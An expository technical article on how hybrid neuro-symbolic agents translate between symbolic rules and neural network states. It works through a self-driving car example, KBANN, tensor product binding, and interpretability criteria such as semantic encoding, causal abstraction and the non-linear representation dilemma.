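# Translating between symbolic and neural representations in hybrid agents

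## What is a hybrid agent, and what does it have to translate?

A hybrid agent is a computer system that perceives and acts using two kinds of representation. Part of its information consists of rules, beliefs and plans written as symbols, which are named items that a program combines step by step. The rest consists of numbers in a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units with connections adjusted by training. *Towards Integrated Neural-Symbolic Systems for Human-Level AI* (Besold and Kühnberger, 2015) gives the usual reasons for wanting both: networks learn from examples and cope with noisy input, while symbols are easier for people to interpret and control directly. Many recent designs use a large language model as the network. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes one, ChatBDI, which joins a language model to an older kind of agent program with explicit beliefs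 and goals.

Neither part can use the other's information directly. A logical rule does not apply to a list of a million numbers, and a network cannot process the word "pedestrian" until something turns it into numbers. So the agent has to translate in both directions, and anyone who relies on it needs to know whether the translation is right. Correct translation matters most when the information is about the agent itself. An inspector who reads an agent's goals in its symbolic part learns something about its network only if the two parts correspond.

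### Symbols, units and weights

A symbolic representation is information held as discrete, named items that explicit rules combine. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) gives a stricter definition with eight conditions. In brief, a symbol system has tokens of arbitrary shape and explicit rules for manipulating them, which are themselves written in tokens. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, not their meanings. Simple tokens combine into composite ones, and the whole system can be given a consistent interpretation. A thermostat fails the definition because, although its behavior fits the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", that rule isn't written anywhere inside it.

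From here on, the example is a car with a front camera. Its symbolic part has a knowledge base, which is a set of logical statements that the system treats as true. This knowledge base holds a single rule: stop if `pedestrian` or `red_light` is true. Those two names are concepts, meaning named variables whose values a network supplies and symbolic rules use.

The network works differently. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, describes the basic machinery, which has changed little since. Each unit carries a number, its activation. Each connection carries another number, its weight. The influence of one unit on the next is the activation of the first multiplied by the weight between them. In the most common design a unit adds up all the influences on it and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f:

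aⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit i to unit j. Training changes the weights until suitable outputs follow from given inputs. Modern networks have millions, billions or trillions of weights, according to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*

This is sub-symbolic because a single unit need not stand for anything a person could name. In Smolensky's account, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. One of his examples is a 1986 network that turned English verbs into their past tenses. It represented "go" as a large pattern over phonetic features, including "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Some patterns are closer to each other than others, and the network's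 generalisations depend heavily on these distances. Symbols have no such distances between them, so the car's rule can't make use of the resemblance between a pedestrian and a cyclist.

### From a camera image to the brake

The car's symbolic part is a BDI agent, a common design in which a programmer writes the agent in terms of explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans the agent has committed to). The idea comes from Michael Bratman's philosophical work on human practical reasoning. Rao and Georgeff (1995) connected the theory to working software, including an air-traffic management system then in trials at Sydney airport. The mental terms have a technical sense, and a belief in the car is an entry in a table. Rao (1996) gave one BDI language an operational semantics (formal rules for which step an agent may take next) and observed that implemented systems have tended to treat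 all three attitudes as data structures.

Suppose the camera captures one image (the numbers here are invented). The software sets the network's input units to the image's grid of brightness values, and activation passes through the intermediate units to two output units, which settle at 0.93 and 0.08. The engineers trained the first output to go up when a pedestrian is in view, and the second when a traffic light is red. A few lines of code compare each output with a threshold of 0.5 and set `pedestrian` = true and `red_light` = false. A belief revision function then enters both values in the table. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) describes this function as the component that updates a BDI agent's beliefs from what it perceives. The rule now applies, and the agent adopts the intention `stop`.

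The threshold discards information. An output of 0.51 would have produced the same belief as 0.93, and the same later steps. A designer can partly address this by making the adoption of a belief a separate decision. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this for agents built on generative models, where the model may propose beliefs and the surrounding program adopts or revises them by explicit rules. For example, the car's program might adopt a belief only after three successive frames above the threshold.

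A second translation runs the other way, from symbols to numbers, because `stop` does not specify how hard to brake. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) mentions deciding how hard to press the pedal to avoid a pedestrian as a case of reasoning that seems to happen below the level of symbols. Suppose a second network sets the brake pressure. It needs `stop` as a number on one of its input units, and it also needs the pedestrian's distance. The belief `pedestrian` does not contain that distance, so the designer must either add more beliefs or connect the first network directly to the second, bypassing the symbols. With a direct connection, the belief table no longer holds everything that determines how the car brakes.

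Naming the outputs creates a further gap. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that the labels people put on a network's nodes play no part in its operation, so renaming the nodes doesn't change what the network computes. In a hybrid agent, the labels matter at the interface, where the neural and symbolic parts exchange information. Swapping the two names in the car would make its beliefs wrong whenever only one of the two hazards is present, but the car would still stop on exactly the same occasions because the rule treats both concepts alike. This is a small example of a reasoning shortcut, in which a system gives the right answers and obeys its rules even though its concepts are linked to the wrong things.

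### State and knowledge

The image example involved only the car's momentary state, meaning its activations while it processed one frame and the beliefs it held at that time. Both change with the next frame. The weights and the rule stay fixed and make up the car's standing knowledge. Smolensky makes the same distinction within the network, where the list of activations is the state and the weights function as a program.

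A hybrid agent may need to do four kinds of translation. It may translate symbols into a neural network's weights or into its activations, which is called encoding, and it may translate either of these into symbols, which is called extraction.

| | Encoding (symbols to network) | Extraction (network to symbols) |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary state | Set an input unit of the brake network to 1 when the intention is `stop` | Turn an output of 0.93 into the belief `pedestrian` |
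| Standing knowledge | Build the stopping rule into a network's weights | Write down, as a rule, what the trained network responds to |

The two rows need different evidence. A mistake about a state is a wrong belief about one image, which a person standing in the street could point out. A rule extracted from the weights is a claim about every image the camera might ever deliver, and nobody can check them all. Harnad's thermostat example applies here too. If engineers train a single network to go straight from camera to brake, and it brakes for pedestrians and red lights, the stopping rule may describe its behaviour very well without corresponding to any component inside it.

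### Whether networks hold symbols at all

How much can be extracted from a network depends on what it contains, and researchers have disagreed about that since the 1980s. Smolensky held that a complete, formal and precise account of a network's intuitive processing is generally feasible only at the level of units. He argued that descriptions in terms of concepts are incomplete, informal or approximate, and compared the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics. He expected a symbolic description to fit closely when a network carries out conscious, step-by-step rule application, but more crudely for perception and skilled judgement. If he is right, we should expect rules extracted from the car's vision network to be approximate, however good the method.

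Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded, more harshly, that networks as such do not explain how minds work. They compared two machines. The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever "A&B" appears it writes "A". Its operation depends on the fact that the expression "A&B" physically contains "A". The second is a network in which exciting a node labelled "A&B" excites a connected node labelled "A", but no part of the first node means A. They argued that human thought is like the first machine because it is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by the parts the two thoughts share. A network without shared parts might have one ability and lack the other, in the way that someone can memorise half a phrase book. They granted that a network can implement a symbol system, as any computing hardware can.

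The argument continues. Griffiths and colleagues hold that modern networks combine ideas about as flexibly as people do when both are judged by the same empirical standards, and that this removes much of the old case for symbols in the mind. In their view, symbolic systems describe the problems a mind has to solve, and networks give an increasingly complete account of how it approximates the solutions. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026). They re-examined a well-known 2023 result by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had trained a network on many small artificial languages in which words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network struggled with rules slightly outside its training range and was unsystematic even on many problems within it.

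That experiment tested one specialised network, so it is weak evidence about what large language models can do. Their conceptual point applies more widely. Imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stores them as a plain list would behave perfectly, but nothing in the list explains why those four belong together. Systematic behaviour therefore does not show that a system has the parts a symbolic description mentions. I think this is the part of the dispute that matters for translation in practice, since it applies whichever side is right about the human mind.

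### What ties a symbol to the world

Even when an agent has symbols, something must connect them to the things they stand for. This connection is called grounding. Harnad illustrated the problem with a person who tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more meaningless characters. A knowledge base on its own has the same problem, since nothing in the car's rule connects `pedestrian` to people.

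Harnad's proposed remedy was itself a hybrid. Networks learn which features of the sensory input reliably identify a category, and so connect a basic name to its objects. Composite symbols inherit that connection, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight from the description "horse & stripes". Errors are presumably inherited too, so a badly grounded "horse" would also spoil "zebra". However, Harnad did not want a free-standing symbolic module fed by a perception system, which is roughly what the car has.

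Silver and Mitchell propose that symbols are primarily tools for communication, both between agents and within a single agent. In their account, thinking takes place in patterns of neural activity, while symbols are used to describe and justify it and to constrain what the agent infers and learns. Part of their evidence comes from brain recordings. When people read a word, its length becomes detectable in their brain activity after 100 to 150 milliseconds, while the full pattern for its meaning takes about 400. This supports a separation between the code for a word and the code for its meaning, but it does not show which code is used for reasoning. In an experiment relevant to the claim about learning, neural networks learned arithmetic on images of handwritten digits better when they also had to output a code for each digit.

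If the hypothesis holds for artificial agents, an agent's symbolic account of its reasoning is a description produced alongside or after that reasoning, and it can be wrong. Silver and Mitchell cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that the reasons people give for their actions are often not the causes of those actions.

### Turning "right" into a test

Operationalising correctness means turning "the translation is right" into a procedure with a pass or fail result. In a simple first attempt for the belief `pedestrian`, an engineer could show the car 10,000 street scenes that people have labelled, compare the belief with the label each time, and fail the car if the two disagree on more than ten scenes. The procedure fixes the inputs, the standard of comparison and the tolerance, so two engineers who ran it would reach the same verdict.

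Harnad proposed a more general pair of tests. The formal test is whether the system meets the eight conditions for a symbol system, and the behavioural test is whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. Neither tests the translation separately. The car's rule could pass the formal test whatever the network does. The behavioural test covers the whole system at once, and there is no finite list of objects to work through.

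The street-scene test works because people can look at the street and say what the answer should have been. They can't check patterns in the middle of a network this way. Smolensky wrote in 1988 that there were "no systematic or general answers" to the question of which patterns correspond to which concepts, and each model at the time used its own procedure for relating the two. Mathematical results since then have not supplied a general answer. Besold and Kühnberger reviewed proofs that symbolic and neural systems are equivalent in principle in what they can represent and solve. Those proofs establish that a counterpart exists in the other kind of system, but they give no method for constructing it.

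## What would make a translation correct?

When nobody can determine the right answer by observing the environment, a definition of correctness has to compare the symbolic and neural parts with each other. Researchers have proposed several such definitions, and each gives a clear result for a small system. But a person has to make some choice before applying each definition, and the result can change with that choice.

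### Settling on the right facts

A knowledge base has a meaning independent of any network. Logicians identify this meaning with its satisfying assignments, the choices of true or false for every variable that make all the statements true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, use these assignments as the standard for what they call a semantic encoding.

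Their definition starts from an encoding function, which maps each state of the network to a set of truth assignments. Only some states count, namely those that the network settles into or keeps coming back to. An aggregation rule, usually union or intersection, combines the assignments from those states into a single set M(N). If M(L) is the set of satisfying assignments of the knowledge base L, the network must at least meet this condition:

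∅ ⊂ M(N) ⊆ M(L)

The network must represent at least one assignment, and every assignment it represents must satisfy L. A full semantic encoding also requires that a statement follow from L exactly when it is true in every assignment in M(N), the set of assignments the network represents.

Their smallest example uses the knowledge base "C if A; C if B; A". If A is `pedestrian`, B is `red_light` and C is `stop`, this is the car's stopping rule plus the fact that a pedestrian is in view. The network has one unit for each variable and a hidden unit h, which stands for nothing in the knowledge base. Connections of weight 1 run from A to h, from B to h and from h to C. Each unit also has a bias, a fixed number added to its input, which is 1 for A and −1 for the others. All units update simultaneously, and each becomes 1 if its total input is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. So A always becomes 1,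 B always becomes 0, h becomes 1 if A or B was 1, and C copies the previous value of h.

| Update | A | B | h | C | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The state contradicts the fact A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | The biases set A and B; h responds to the old B, and C to the old h |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A keeps h at 1, and C now responds to h |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Nothing changes |

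The network reaches this stable state within three updates from any of its 16 possible starting states. The encoding function translates the state as A true, B false and C true, which satisfies the knowledge base.

A second assignment, with all three variables true, also satisfies it, but the network never settles there. Whether this matters depends on the logic. Ordinary logic leaves B open, so a network that always makes B false meets only the weaker condition. Logic programming treats anything the rules can't derive as false, so the stable state is exactly right. Odense and d'Avila Garcez call the network and the program equivalent in this sense. For the car, the choice of logic determines whether the settled state means "there is no red light" or only "no rule has established a red light".

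A network can be a correct translation without settling into a stable state. Odense and d'Avila Garcez also give a two-unit network for the statement that A and B are both true or both false. It alternates forever between both units off and both units on. Each state supplies one assignment that satisfies the statement, and their union supplies both. They compare this alternation to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see alternately in two ways.

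The difficulty is deciding which encoding functions to allow. If any function is allowed, a network with a single stable state encodes every knowledge base that has a satisfying assignment, since that state can be mapped to the whole set of satisfying assignments. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the same point about physical systems, which can be matched to any automaton if the correspondence is chosen freely. Requiring one unit per variable is too strict, because no finite network could then encode a knowledge base about infinitely many objects. Odense and d'Avila Garcez define a class in between, in which some units select a statement and others hold its truth value. They expect a sensible function to preserve some structure of the logic, but they leave open which structure, since it varies between logics.

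The definition also doesn't refer to the world. If we dropped the fact A and kept the two rules, the car with its two labels swapped would still satisfy it.

### Supporting the right plans

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) begin with what the symbols are for. Their agent has a collection of skills, such as opening a door. Each skill has a set of states from which it can start and a control program that runs until a stopping condition holds. A symbol is a name for a set of low-level states, together with a test the agent can run to check whether its current state is in that set.

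The symbols are good enough if they allow the agent to work out which plans it can carry out. Take a plan with two skills, o₁ and o₂, and let Z₀ be the set of states the agent might begin in. Write I₁ and I₂ for the sets of states in which the skills can start, and Z₁ for the set of states in which o₁ might leave the agent. The plan is certain to be executable if and only if

Z₀ ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂

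A longer plan adds one such condition for each step. Konidaris and colleagues prove that an agent can check every possible plan if it can name the starting set of each skill and compute the set of states the skill leads to. They argue that both abilities are necessary, so any other correct check must express the same condition.

One of their examples is a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock. It has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key, and using it. Four true-or-false variables are enough for planning: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. The same four are enough whether the robot moves in a small grid or senses a real room through cameras, because the skills handle the extra complexity. They also built a physical robot that learned its own symbols from sensor data. One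 of these symbols meant that a cupboard door was open, and the robot needed it to plan to take out a bottle.

This criterion is more definite than semantic encoding, but it rests on strong assumptions, including that someone has already supplied the skills. The basic theorem covers only plans that succeed with certainty, although Konidaris and colleagues extend the approach to uncertain outcomes by replacing sets of states with probability distributions. Computing where a skill leads can also be "arbitrarily hard", because a skill might take every starting state to its own unrelated end state, which no short description could capture. Their practical method therefore needs skills with a regular structure, such as those that reach the same goal wherever they begin. "Walk through the door you are facing" doesn't qualify, because the result depends on the door, but a designer can split it into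 a separate skill for each door.

A translation that passes this test may also leave out distinctions an inspector cares about. Suppose the car has just two skills, `brake`, which it can always start, and `drive_on`, which it can start only when the way is clear. It can plan with a single symbol for "the way is clear" and needs no separate symbols for pedestrians and red lights, since neither skill treats them differently. Its symbols could therefore be perfect for planning without showing whether it can recognise a person. They may also stop working when the task changes, because the framework grounds them in the current task. *Learning Portable Representations* identifies this as a major shortcoming of the framework.

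### Translating first or computing first

Another way to define correctness compares two routes. Starting from a state of the network, one can translate it into beliefs and then reason with them. Or one can let the network compute and translate the result. If T is the translation, N a step of the network and R a step of reasoning, the two routes should end in the same place for every state x:

T(N(x)) = R(T(x))

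Mathematicians say that such operations commute. We can check this for the four-unit network above. A step of reasoning here means applying all the rules once to the current beliefs, so that facts become true and anything without support becomes false. The starting state (0,1,0,1) translates as A false, B true and C true, and one step of reasoning gives A true, B false and C true. On the other route, one update of the network gives (1,0,1,0), which translates as A true, B false and C false, so the two routes give different values for C.

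The routes disagree because a signal from B takes one update to reach h and another to reach C. If we count two updates of the network as one step of reasoning, the routes agree from all 16 states. The framework of Odense and d'Avila Garcez has a parameter for this, called the computation time. Even in a network with four units, whether the translation counts as correct depends on which moments we choose to compare.

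Checking a network only in normal operation is not enough, because it may reach the right answers by some other method. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) tests this on networks trained on images of handwritten digits, where one part of the image points to the part that determines the answer. The experimenters could not tell from accuracy on ordinary images what the networks were reading. When they overwrote values inside the networks, the designers' intended explanation mispredicted 52% of the results. The paper also proves that whatever explanation an auditor reports from observation alone, some network that fits all the observations will violate it on at least 36% of these interventions, however many observations there are.

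Causal abstraction closes this gap by adding interventions to the commuting condition. It treats both the network and a proposed algorithm as systems of causes and effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level system, such as a network, and H is the high-level algorithm. An intervention i on L corresponds to an intervention ω(i) on H, and τ translates between their states. Altering the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding alteration to the algorithm and running it.

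The main example is a task with four items, split into two pairs. The system must answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The proposed algorithm computes B₁ (whether the first two items match) and B₂ (whether the last two match), then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are the same. In a hand-built network, two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). These values are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so together the two units encode B₁. Another two units do the same for B₂.

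To test this claim, researchers take two inputs, such as (1,1,0,1), where only the first pair is equal, and (1,0,0,0), where only the second is. The answer for both is no. They then run the network on the first input but replace the activations of the two B₁ units with their values from the second. If those units carry B₁, both pairs now count as unequal and the output must change to yes. Neither input gives that answer on its own, so a network that passes has combined the parts in the way the algorithm predicts. They call this an interchange intervention and report the share of such tests in which network and algorithm agree.

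Trained networks rarely have groups of units that match an algorithm's variables so neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that networks trained on the pairs task learned it, but that researchers could find no groups of units matching B₁ and B₂ until they rotated the axes. In a layer with two units, for example, this might mean looking at the sum and the difference of the activations rather than at each unit separately. The standard method, distributed alignment search, leaves the network unchanged and trains a rotation until interchange interventions produce the algorithm's outputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies this kind of search to Llama, a large language model, to find out how it reasons about cyclic concepts.

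*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm and a network can agree under all corresponding interventions even when nothing shows which part of the network represents which variable. Identifying those parts requires a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own separate part of the network. An inspector who wants to read one particular belief needs this stricter form.

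### Matching any network to any algorithm

If a rotation is allowed before the comparison, why not a more complicated transformation? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some limit the test becomes empty. Under five assumptions, a suitable transformation makes any algorithm match any network perfectly. The assumptions are fairly mild:

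- The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some state of every layer.
- The network is large enough, and ordered in the right way, for the algorithm's variables to fit.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third conditions. If the activations still identify the input exactly, a flexible enough transformation can recover any variable from them, even one the network never computes. And because every output is reachable, the transformation can map the altered state to one that produces whatever output the algorithm requires.

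The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after an introduction naming Juana and Kristi. The algorithm being tested records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Sutter and colleagues tried to match it to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, of which only the larger ones had learned the task. With a non-linear transformation, the algorithm matched even models with random, untrained weights in 100% of the interventions. These models had not learned any structure from training, so the transformation must have supplied it.

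Such a transformation can be hard to learn. On the pairs task, one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% agreement with every kind of transformation the researchers tried, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect match exists. They attribute this to a transformation with too little capacity. A practical test can therefore fail despite the theorem, but a pass is still weak evidence unless we know how flexible the transformation was.

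The usual reply is to allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. This relies on the hypothesis that networks store concepts along straight directions in the space of activations, which is somewhat plausible because later layers can easily read information stored that way. In the Pythia experiment, agreement under linear maps rose as the model learned the task, as it should under a good test. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument. The hypothesis also has exceptions, such as the small networks Geiger and colleagues mention, which were trained to repeat sequences of symbols and store an item's position in the size of a pattern rather than in its direction.

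Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. They imagine a language model that handles English grammar correctly. Someone adds a unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1), but doesn't connect it to any later part of the model. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose we treat position along a line at 45 degrees between the two as a single variable, and copy its value from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man. The state moves one step along the gender axis and, because the line is tilted, one step along the verb axis too. If that step is large enough, "is" becomes "are". We would then wrongly conclude from the test that the model has a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

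They found the same effect in real models. One plausible proposal, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, was that language models add two-digit numbers with a "carry the one" variable. If so, replacing that variable's value while a model computes 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should give 81 instead of 91. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, rotations found no such variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions the map had found. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random dimensions left it at about 99.1%, so the model evidently had little need of them. This is strong evidence against the proposed carry variable but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the model may still represent the carry in some non-linear way.

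*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter limit by using linear maps that can magnify a difference only by a bounded amount. This would block the step in the general construction of parasite features that amplifies a small difference until it changes the output, but it would not block all parasite features. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, which magnify nothing, though under stricter assumptions.

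Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that matches it under some transformation, because each match gives a way to control the network. But they deny that every such match explains the network. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried, and perhaps after further training. The Pythia experiment gives this view some support, because the learned non-linear transformation failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Prediction on new inputs therefore seems a better safeguard than a fixed limit on the transformation. But someone still has to decide which new inputs are a fair test, and a map that transfers to new names might not transfer to a new language.

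### When two agents must share a variable

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned probabilistic models of the same environment. Both make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different internal variables, called latents. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, without knowing what his is.

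Her latent Λ has to meet two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The other condition, redundancy, is that either observable alone is enough to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A latent that meets both conditions, such as the temperature of a gas, is a natural latent. We can find the temperature by measuring any large enough chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about a distant one.

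Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain everything they have in common. If Alice can work out her latent from either one alone, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so the guarantee requires Alice's latent to be computable from each one alone, which is the redundancy condition. The result also holds under small errors in the conditions.

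For the car, X₁ and X₂ might be two camera frames taken a moment apart. If either frame alone shows whether a pedestrian is in view, `pedestrian` is redundant. Any system whose internal variables account for everything the two frames have in common must then contain that information in some form. However, the car's vision network was trained only to produce two outputs, so it need not account for everything the frames share. The rules in the knowledge base do not predict camera images, so the two halves of the car do not meet the theorem's starting assumption. Natural latents also don't always exist. Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees that a translation exists but does not limit how complicated it may be.

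### What a large trained network leaves open

Engineers who build a network from a knowledge base know what the network is supposed to mean, but a network trained on examples has no such reference. An investigator can propose a knowledge base and test for a semantic encoding, but a failure might mean that either the knowledge base or the encoding function was wrong. The number of states is also a problem, because the definition covers every state a network settles into, and a vision network settles into a different one for each fixed camera image.

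Causal abstraction also needs a reference. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that existing methods specify the high-level algorithm as a complete program that produces the expected output. This is feasible for addition or for comparing pairs of shapes, but nobody can write such a program for recognising a pedestrian, which is why engineers train networks to do it.

The planning criterion avoids this problem because the agent's own skills determine what the symbols have to mean. But it requires a list of those skills. A warehouse robot may have a dozen, while a large language model that responds to any request has no obvious list. An investigator who divided the model's abilities into skills would be making the same kind of choice as one who selects an encoding function.

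A test of a large network can still have a definite result if the investigator states these choices with the result, as in "this network implements this algorithm, under rotations, on these inputs". Two investigators who choose differently may reach opposite verdicts on the same network without either making a mistake.

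## How is symbolic knowledge put into a neural network, and what is lost?

Engineers can build a rule into a network, but it is hard to preserve the rule's meaning while the network learns and computes. Encoding methods differ in how much of a rule's structure they preserve. One older method gives every statement its own unit, while some recent methods change a fact in a language model although nobody knows everywhere the model uses that fact.

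### Compiling rules into weights

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, described KBANN, a program that turns if-then rules into a network and then trains it on examples. Each fact and each conclusion becomes a unit. If a rule joins its conditions with "and", KBANN gives the connection from each positive condition a weight ω and the connection from each negated condition a weight −ω. The unit for the conclusion gets a threshold of (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of positive conditions. Its activation is then

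a = 1 / (1 + e^−(input − threshold))

which is close to 1 when the input is well above the threshold and close to 0 when it is well below. Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 worked well.

Suppose the car has the rule "`go` if `green_light` and `lane_clear` and not `pedestrian`". The rule has two positive conditions, so the threshold is 1.5 × 4 = 6.

| `green_light` | `lane_clear` | `pedestrian` | Input | Input − threshold | Activation of `go` |
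|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

For conditions joined by "or", as in the stopping rule, the threshold is ω/2, so any single condition is enough to activate the unit. When two rules that each have several conditions lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own intermediate unit. Otherwise, half the conditions of one rule and half those of the other could together activate the conclusion even though neither rule applied.

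The translation is approximate even before training, because the units output 0.88 and 0.12 where the logic has 1 and 0. These errors grow along a chain of rules. If two units at 0.88 feed a two-condition "and" rule, the unit for that rule outputs only 0.74, and a third rule fed by two units at 0.74 outputs 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network would then reject a conclusion that follows from the rules. A larger ω prevents this, but it also pushes the outputs closer to 0 and 1, where standard training changes the network little even when the outputs are wrong. Towell and Shavlik had to use a different error function for this reason.

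Before training, KBANN also adds connections with near-zero weights between neighbouring layers, so that a unit can come to depend on facts that were not in its rule. Training then adjusts all the weights. In the car, the connection from `raining` to the `go` unit might become strong, or the connection from `lane_clear` might weaken until `lane_clear` is no longer required.

KBANN's best-known test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before genes. On their own, the rules, taken from the biological literature, rejected all 106 examples, including the 53 real promoters. After training on 80 examples, KBANN's network misclassified 7.5% of new ones, against 14.2% for FOCL, a program that revises rules directly. Starting with the rules also let KBANN come within five percentage points of its final error rate after about 15 examples, while an ordinary network needed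 more than 50. On a second DNA task with thousands of examples, however, the ordinary network's final error rate was about two percentage points lower than KBANN's.

The rules were a useful starting point, but the network succeeded by departing from them, because a network that stayed faithful to them would have rejected every promoter. An engineer who needs to preserve a rule can mark it as a definition. KBANN then keeps the rule's weights fixed, which also means training can't correct the rule. For the other rules, a network that began as a correct encoding, in a sense such as that of Odense and d'Avila Garcez, may no longer be one after training.

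After training, a unit's name may also no longer describe what the unit represents. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, assume that training does not much change what each unit means. They found this was usually true in the networks they examined, but they cite earlier work suggesting that it may not hold in general.

### Binding names to roles

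KBANN cannot handle rules with variables. The rule "Give way to any vehicle that has its siren on" would need a separate copy for every vehicle, because a unit stands for one fixed statement. For the same reason, a network with one unit for "bus" and one for "cyclist" can't show which of them is in front.

Smolensky's tensor product method represents each role, and each thing that fills a role (its filler), as a list of numbers, or vector. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the whole scene.

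For example, let bus = (3, 1) and cyclist = (1, 3), and let the roles be front = (1, 0) and behind = (0, 1). With the bus in front, the two grids and their sum, written row by row, are

[3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 3] = [3 1; 1 3]

Putting the cyclist in front gives [1 3; 3 1] instead, so the code distinguishes the two scenes. Multiplying the grid by the front vector recovers whatever is in front. In the first scene this gives (3, 1), which is exactly the bus's vector.

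That worked because the role vectors were at right angles. Suppose behind is (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with front by 0.6. The same question now returns the bus plus 0.6 of the cyclist, or (3.6, 2.8). To turn this back into a name, a program multiplies it number by number with each stored vector, adds the products, and picks the name with the highest total. The bus still has the higher total, 13.6 to the cyclist's 12.0, but without the overlap the totals were 10 and 6. Each further pair can add more noise, until the program picks a wrong name.

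Grids have another disadvantage, which is size. Binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers gives a million numbers, and binding the result to a third gives a billion. Vector-symbolic codes avoid this by compressing each binding back to the original length. In the version that Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, use, the operation is circular convolution, written ⊛, which adds up the products in the grid along its wrapped-around diagonals. The number 842 becomes

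x = hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2

where each word and digit stands for a vector. Binding x with a rearranged copy of "tens" gives approximately the vector for 4. The approximation is usable because the number of vectors that barely overlap grows exponentially with their length.

Dhanraj and Eliasmith applied this code to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. They gave it questions such as "What is 842 mod 910?" and trained a linear encoder to turn its activations at layer 17 of 32 into a vector containing both numbers and the problem type. A program unbinds the problem type and runs an ordinary Python function on the numbers. A linear decoder then turns the answer back into activations, which the system averages with the originals before the model continues.

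On multiplication, where the model had to give the last three digits of the product, this raised accuracy from 0% to 97.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 20%. The gain was smaller on squaring one number and finding the remainder after dividing by another, from 3% to 65.3%. The Python function does not make arithmetic mistakes, so the remaining errors must come from translation. The encoder misread only 1% to 2% of digits, which seems too little to explain a failure rate of 35%, so putting symbols back into the network was apparently harder than reading them out. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that inserting the answer at a single layer is harder when the model's own computation is complex.

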